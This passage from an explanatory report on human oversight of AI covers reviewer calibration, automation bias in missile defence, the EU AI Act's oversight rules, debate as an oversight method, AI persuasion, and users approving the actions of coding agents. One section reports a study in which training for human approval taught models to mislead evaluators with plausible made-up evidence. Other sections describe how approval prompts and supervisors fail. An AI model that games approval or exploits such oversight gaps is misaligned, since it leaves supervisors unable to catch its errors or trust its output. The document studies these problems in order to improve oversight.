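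Going with the more confident person can also waste a good colleague's judgment. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B were each right 70% of the time, but B was always more confident. B would win every disagreement, so the pair would do no better than B alone. Now suppose calibration training lowers all of B's confidence ratings by 20 points, to 75% when B is right and 65% when B is wrong. A is always 70% confident, so B would now win a disagreement only when right. On a yes-or-no question, if their mistakes are unrelated, the pair would be right about 91% of the time. Calibration training could therefore help a team even if it does nothing for a reviewer working alone.

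Going with the more confident reviewer wouldn't help when reviewers share a mistaken rule. Asher Koriat (2012) found that picking the more confident person's answer helped on questions most people got right but did harm on questions most people got wrong, where the more confident person had usually made the common mistake. If two lawyers have both learned an outdated rule, their confidence will be a poor guide to whether the AI's contract is sound.

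An employer can test reviewers instead of relying on their confidence. Roger Cooke's method for combining expert forecasts includes questions to which the organisers already know the answers. Experts give a range for each answer, and their forecasts get more weight if the ranges are well calibrated and narrow. Experts who do badly enough get no weight, however distinguished they are. Planted errors, mixed with outputs known to be right, could test reviewers in the same way.

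Test results can show how seriously to take each person's objections. Anna and Ben, from the earlier table, both catch 60% of errors, but Anna objects to 1% of correct outputs and Ben to 10%. Anna is therefore 60 times as likely to object to a faulty output as to a correct one, and Ben is six times as likely. If 1% of outputs are faulty, about 38% of Anna's objections will be right, compared with about 6% of Ben's.

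| Who objects | Chance that the output is faulty |
|---|---|
| Ben only | 2% |
| Anna only | 21% |
| Both | 78% |

These figures assume that Anna's and Ben's judgments of any given output are independent. If they tend to suspect the same harmless oddities, an objection from both is weaker evidence of an error than the table implies. The employer would also need to test them on enough correct outputs to estimate how often they make rare false corrections. With 50 correct outputs, it could hardly tell a 1% rate from a 4% rate.

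### Patriot and AEGIS

An organisation's rules and training can influence how much its people trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles and can fire without a human command. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics faulted its training for relying on rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment might be wrong.

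Both approaches failed at least once. During the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot system misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had confirmed the wrong target. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

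In the terms used for AI reviewers, the Patriot crews missed errors and the Vincennes crew made a false correction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build in a bias towards the machine or towards people, and that each carries risks, especially under stress. A handful of accidents involving two systems can't show which approach is safer. The crews also faced different threats, and nobody measured how confident they were in themselves or the machines. But the Vincennes case shows that several trained people can share a mistake without any of them correcting it.

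### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias.

Teaching people about automation bias is probably not enough to prevent missed errors. In Skitka's experiment with crews, participants who learned about the bias followed on average 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But both groups overlooked just as many of the events that the aid had failed to announce. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, had no significant effect.

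The Act requires two people only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a surveillance camera. The system's user may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

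The EU has postponed the application of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Requiring two people to check a biometric match separately should help keep their judgments independent. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so an organisation that wants to know whether its two checkers would stop a false match will have to test them with false matches.

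## What changes when the AI is more capable than its supervisor?

When an AI is much better at a task than its supervisor, the supervisor's own answer is no longer a useful check, because if the two disagree, she is probably the one who is wrong. She can still catch errors if she is given something easier to judge than the whole task, such as a test result or a second AI's objections, but this help has had modest effects in experiments. Approving an agent's actions one at a time seems to work badly. In one large test, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. The studies mostly measured how sure people were of individual verdicts. None reports asking people what share of the AI's errors they expected to catch, so the studies provide little evidence about overconfidence in checking.

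### Very hard diagnoses

*Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

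The physicians in the new study could use reference materials, which answers one objection to Microsoft's earlier results. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's system diagnosed up to 85% of such cases. The physicians scored 19.9%, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. A hospital would also send many of these patients to a specialist, so the gap in practice may be smaller.

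Suppose one of the physicians from the new study supervised the AI on 100 very hard cases, and her mistakes were independent of the AI's. The AI would get 17 cases wrong, and she would have made the right diagnosis in about six of those. She would also have been wrong in 53 of the 83 cases that the AI got right. When only one of them was right, it would be the AI nine times out of ten. Six is probably too high, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too.

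As in the earlier example of a reviewer who disagrees with an AI, a supervisor who trusted her own skill more would catch a few errors but make many more false corrections. She needs a check that doesn't depend on her own judgment. Sometimes one exists, because confirming an answer can be much easier than finding it. A physician who would never have thought of a rare infection can still order the blood test for it. But when a treatment plan's effects take years to appear, she may have little to judge it by except how convincing the AI's reasoning sounds.

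### Experience with weaker systems

A supervisor's view of how well she catches errors may also be outdated. Suppose she has spent years reviewing an AI that makes 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs, and that she catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A better model then replaces it and makes far fewer errors, but most of them are subtle.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors she catches | Detection rate |
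|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 80 | 20 | 76 | 76% |
| New AI | 4 | 16 | 7 | 34% |

She is as good at checking as before. If she believed she caught about three-quarters of the old AI's errors, she was well calibrated, but if she believes the same about the new AI, she is overconfident by about 40 percentage points. She has no obvious reason to change her mind, since subtle errors are also the ones she is least likely to hear about later.

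The new AI is still safer overall, because the supervisor misses 13 errors instead of 24. The danger is that her employer relies on the old detection rate when deciding what the new AI may do. These figures are invented, and researchers still need to test whether supervisors revise their estimates when a better model arrives.

### Training on human approval

Training an AI to win people's approval can unintentionally make its errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. People judged answers each model gave before and after the training, without knowing which version had produced them.

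For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could read the passage and the model's argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. The table gives the share of missed errors on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

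| Task | What the training rewarded | Errors missed before | Errors missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | a model of people's general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | a model of people's ratings on this kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the second row, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, right and wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Their effort hadn't dropped. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence looked more plausible.

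On the reading task, evaluators also became more likely to be completely sure of a wrong answer. Their ratings measured trust in a single answer rather than confidence in their own checking. Wen and colleagues also warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities, because the payments discouraged people from answering "50%".

The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval because that training used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had found that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two such tests, as a substitute for the students' approval. This substitute matched the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students' verdicts matched each other. Evaluators given hours instead of minutes might also have missed fewer errors. But when the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and their remaining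 errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded.

Later experiments have looked for rewards that are harder to exploit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained models with a weaker AI as the judge. The models got better at mathematical reasoning, but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues had models argue against each other during training, and found that they exploited the reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. It remains to be tested whether training through debate would also protect human raters.

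### One adviser or two debaters

Several research teams have worked on scalable oversight, the problem of helping people judge answers they couldn't have produced. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2018, called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. In experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate worked better than a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges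 in this setting, and that judges did even better when the debaters were more persuasive.

Hiding a text from the judges creates an unusual gap, because they could have answered the questions if they had seen it. Debate has had mixed results when no text is hidden. According to Carro and colleagues, one team found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and another found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

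Two recent studies tested human judges on questions about science and technology. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 people in all, on little-known developments such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

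| Study | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both studies favour debate, but the second is weaker evidence than it seems. Its debate group started worse than chance, which left more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups of that size, the final nine-point gap between debate and a single adviser could easily be luck. Nor is 57.6% reliably better than guessing.

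Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration. Judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, where lower is better. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, so judges who heard one adviser did worse than if they had given that answer every time. Judges who heard a debate were still overconfident, mostly when they were more than 80% sure. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often than the others.

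The case for debate depends heavily on how accurate the single adviser is. In both studies the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which would be a very poor record for a real AI. Rahman and colleagues published counts that can be split by whether the adviser was right. When it was wrong, the share of judges with the right answer fell from 61% beforehand to 37% afterwards. When it was right, 84% of judges ended up with the right answer.

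Suppose an AI is right 83% of the time, like the diagnostic system, and people react to it as these judges did. In the debate, one debater defends the AI's answer and the other attacks it, and judges choose the correct side 70% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | AI errors caught | Right answers overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without a supervisor | 0% | 0% | 83% |
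| Supervisor hears only the AI's case | 37% | 16% | 76% |
| Supervisor hears a debate | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Debate nearly doubles the detection rate but also nearly doubles the false corrections, and the AI working alone is more accurate than a person helped by either debate or a single adviser. By this estimate, debate leads to more right answers than a single adviser only if the AI is right less than about 70% of the time. People who knew that the AI was usually right would probably overturn it less, so there may be fewer false corrections in practice. Still, debate, like cognitive forcing, is probably best saved for decisions in which missed errors do the most harm. It also takes time, as each of the COVID-19 sessions lasted about 11 minutes.

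### AI that argues better than people

A supervisor who hears only the AI's side may be hearing it from a very persuasive advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 points for elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

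The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its persuasive effect mostly wore off within months.

People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Persuasion was also more closely related to the total number of checkable claims than to the number of accurate ones.

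None of these people were supervising the AI, and nobody asked them to look for errors. A reviewer who expects mistakes and has time to look things up should do better, but the volume of claims would be a problem for her too. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when limited. If each takes two minutes to check, she would need about 74 minutes for the first and 24 for the second. Limiting the length of an AI's argument would leave the reviewer with less to check, though it wouldn't make the argument more truthful.

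Khan and colleagues found that persuasive debaters helped judges, which may be because both sides in a debate are persuasive. With only one adviser, nobody points out the adviser's weakest claim.

### Approving an agent's actions

Besides checking an AI agent's answers, users often have to approve its actions, because the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what it takes to respond properly to these requests. The user has to judge the step as an expert would and foresee what it might break. She also has to keep track of what the agent has already done and where its plan is heading, often by piecing together information from several places, while trying to get her own work done.

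Mitchell and colleagues argue that people in this position stop paying attention to what they approve, and that long use of agents weakens the skills they need for oversight. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident summaries without reading closely, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training then produces more confident summaries. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from users' own accounts and from other kinds of automation. But the experiment by Wen and colleagues makes the loop plausible, since training for approval led people to approve more wrong answers.

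Checking the work afterwards is not much easier. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that had to find the two American presidents born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, quite possibly longer than answering the question by hand.

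A supervisor who checks only the final answer can miss a faulty method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then of the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists noticed the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. Someone who didn't know how to do the analysis could have read the same steps without seeing anything wrong.

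The same laboratory had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent worked out when a fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly moves its left and right front legs in turn, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall alternately. If they don't, a scientist can see at a glance that something has gone wrong. But the graph wouldn't reveal every error, because the lines would look just as good if the agent shifted all its labels by one video frame.

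Passi and Singh list four things that oversight needs: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to step in before harm is done. They argue that developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect knowledge and observation, without which a supervisor may not know when to pause the system.

### How often people object

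Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe.

Anthropic therefore ran what was in effect a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

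Fatigue and the tendency to miss rare errors could both explain the decline, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The low overall rate may exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where their own files were safe. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was introducing an automatic check to replace most of these prompts. Even so, most of the testers let through a command they could have recognised as dangerous, so the problem was more a lack of attention than a lack of ability.

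Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some users must have rejected plans because they changed their minds rather than because the plans had errors. But a plan is probably easier to judge than one command out of hundreds, because the user knows what she wants even if she couldn't write the code herself.

### Stepping in selectively

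Experienced users check fewer actions, and they may be right to. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, by letting it work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

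There is a good argument for concentrating review on the actions that are hard to undo. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of which would be hard to undo, and its supervisor has 20 minutes. She can spend six seconds on every action or two minutes on each of the ten. The second plan is better if she can tell in advance which ten matter. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, so most approvals protect against mistakes that somebody could fix later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and review actions in batches.

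The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so she seldom needs to interrupt, but once she switches approvals off, interrupting is her only way to stop it. The extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals without any increase in vigilance. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from other users at the start.

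People are also less involved in complex tasks, where they would find the agent's errors hardest to spot. On the same interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks.

Selective supervision depends on knowing when to look, so overconfidence could do a lot of harm. A programmer who overrates her instinct for trouble will switch off approvals too early and still feel in control. As with the bookkeepers' logs, researchers can't tell from usage data whether a user is overconfident or an expert with good reasons to switch approvals off. They could find out by planting harmless errors in sessions that users have chosen not to check step by step.
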